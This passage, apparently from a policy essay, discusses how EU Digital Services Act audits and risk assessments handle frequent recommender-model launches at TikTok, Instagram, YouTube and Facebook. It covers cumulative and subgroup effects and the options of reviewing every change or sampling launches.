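The first audits of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram under the DSA appeared in late 2024. Solarova and colleagues studied these audits, looking at the rules on recommender transparency, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. They found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth.

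The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing and lists five ways to gather evidence: inspecting records, observing a procedure, questioning staff, getting confirmation from third parties and repeating a procedure independently. An auditor could use these to check a launch process, for example by reading the minutes of a launch review or recalculating the result of an A/B test, but the standard doesn't require either. Solarova and colleagues explain that the methods establish whether a control works at the time of the examination and assume it will keep working unless someone deliberately changes it, but ranking systems change constantly.

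X (2025) published an audit report that covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and sets out test procedures and conclusions for each part of the law. A company making ten launches a week would have made about 440 in that time. No article of the law requires a platform to set guardrails, reject a model or publish its A/B tests. Such details could appear as evidence under the articles on risk, but a platform can pass an audit of the other duties without them.

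Auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations can also be misled. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They recommend that auditors create simulated users, vary those users' behaviour and record what the platform recommends. This would test directly for rabbit holes, but it would cover only the models in service at the time and would not reveal which models the company had rejected. The results can also depend on details such as how long each simulated user watches.

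### Which launches are critical?

Instagram launches more than ten models a week. Whether each would need a risk assessment first depends on whether a ranking model counts as a "functionality" and how large an impact must be to count as critical. The company makes the initial judgement, which the Commission can challenge, and the EU's courts can overrule the Commission, but by then the model may have been in use for years.

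Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions change of 2018 altered the aim of the whole feed, so it would have been a strong candidate for an assessment if the law had existed. A change that raises a site-wide metric by 0.05%, like several that YouTube's agents proposed, would hardly seem critical on its own. However, a company could reasonably judge every launch to be minor and still end the year with a very different feed, because 500 launches that each raised time spent by 0.05% would together raise it by 28%, if the gains lasted and compounded.

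The yearly assessment is supposed to cover accumulated effects. To measure them, the company needs a comparison with the older system, such as a holdout. Comparing one year's "medium" rating with the next year's would not reveal a 28% increase.

A test that reports only averages can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose an A/B test has a million users in each group, including 10,000 who are especially vulnerable. With the baseline, 20% of the vulnerable users and 2% of all users see at least ten videos about sadness in a day. The candidate raises the share among vulnerable users to 21.6% and changes nothing for anyone else. Across all users, the share rises by only 0.016 percentage points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the smallest rise the test can reliably detect is about 0.056 points, so the effect would probably go unnoticed. A separate analysis of the vulnerable users could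 just detect it, but the company would have to identify them, which raises privacy problems.

### For and against reviewing every change

In its public replies, TikTok disputes the Commission's description of its app but does not discuss whether regulators should review each ranking change. Other platforms' experience suggests the argument against such reviews would be that most launches have tiny effects, many only make a model faster or cheaper, and reviewing each one would create a backlog. If a review took two weeks and a company proposed ten launches a week, about twenty would be waiting at any time. Each approval would change the baseline, so some pending assessments would be out of date before they were finished. Companies might respond by combining many changes into a few large launches, which would make it harder to find the cause of any harm.

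Reviews could also delay safety measures. Article 34 refers to a critical impact on risks, and does not limit this to changes that increase those risks. On a strict reading, a platform would have to assess even an emergency measure, such as Facebook's promotion of higher-quality news after the 2020 US election, before using it.

Another objection is that the rules are unclear. In May 2025, when the Commission criticised its advertising database, TikTok complained to Euractiv România that the Commission was giving guidance through preliminary findings instead of clear public guidelines. The complaint is stronger for a term like "critical impact", which no final decision has defined. But a detailed definition could have drawbacks. Solarova and colleagues warn that overly standard audit rules may not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms.

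The case for closer review is that companies have a poor record of finding these risks themselves. TikTok launched its rewards programme without first assessing the risks. The metrics that platforms use to approve launches can also improve when a model has effects that regulators consider harmful, so an internal review may approve the model because of those effects. Once a feed has influenced people, withdrawing the model may not undo the effect, as the experiment with X's algorithmic and chronological feeds found for political opinions.

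In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), Dittmer draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok to argue for binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. A ban on using viewing time, for example, would apply to every new model without requiring a review before each launch. However, a company could comply with the ban and still select models for a similar effect.

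Checking a sample of launches would take less work than reviewing them all, and the Commission can already demand the data. It could require a platform to record repeated exposure in every A/B test, then examine a random 20 of the year's 500 launches. If a tenth of the launches had increased repeated exposure beyond an agreed limit, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The Commission could also sample the models the company rejected, to find out whether it had turned down any that reduced repetition on the grounds that people opened the app less often.
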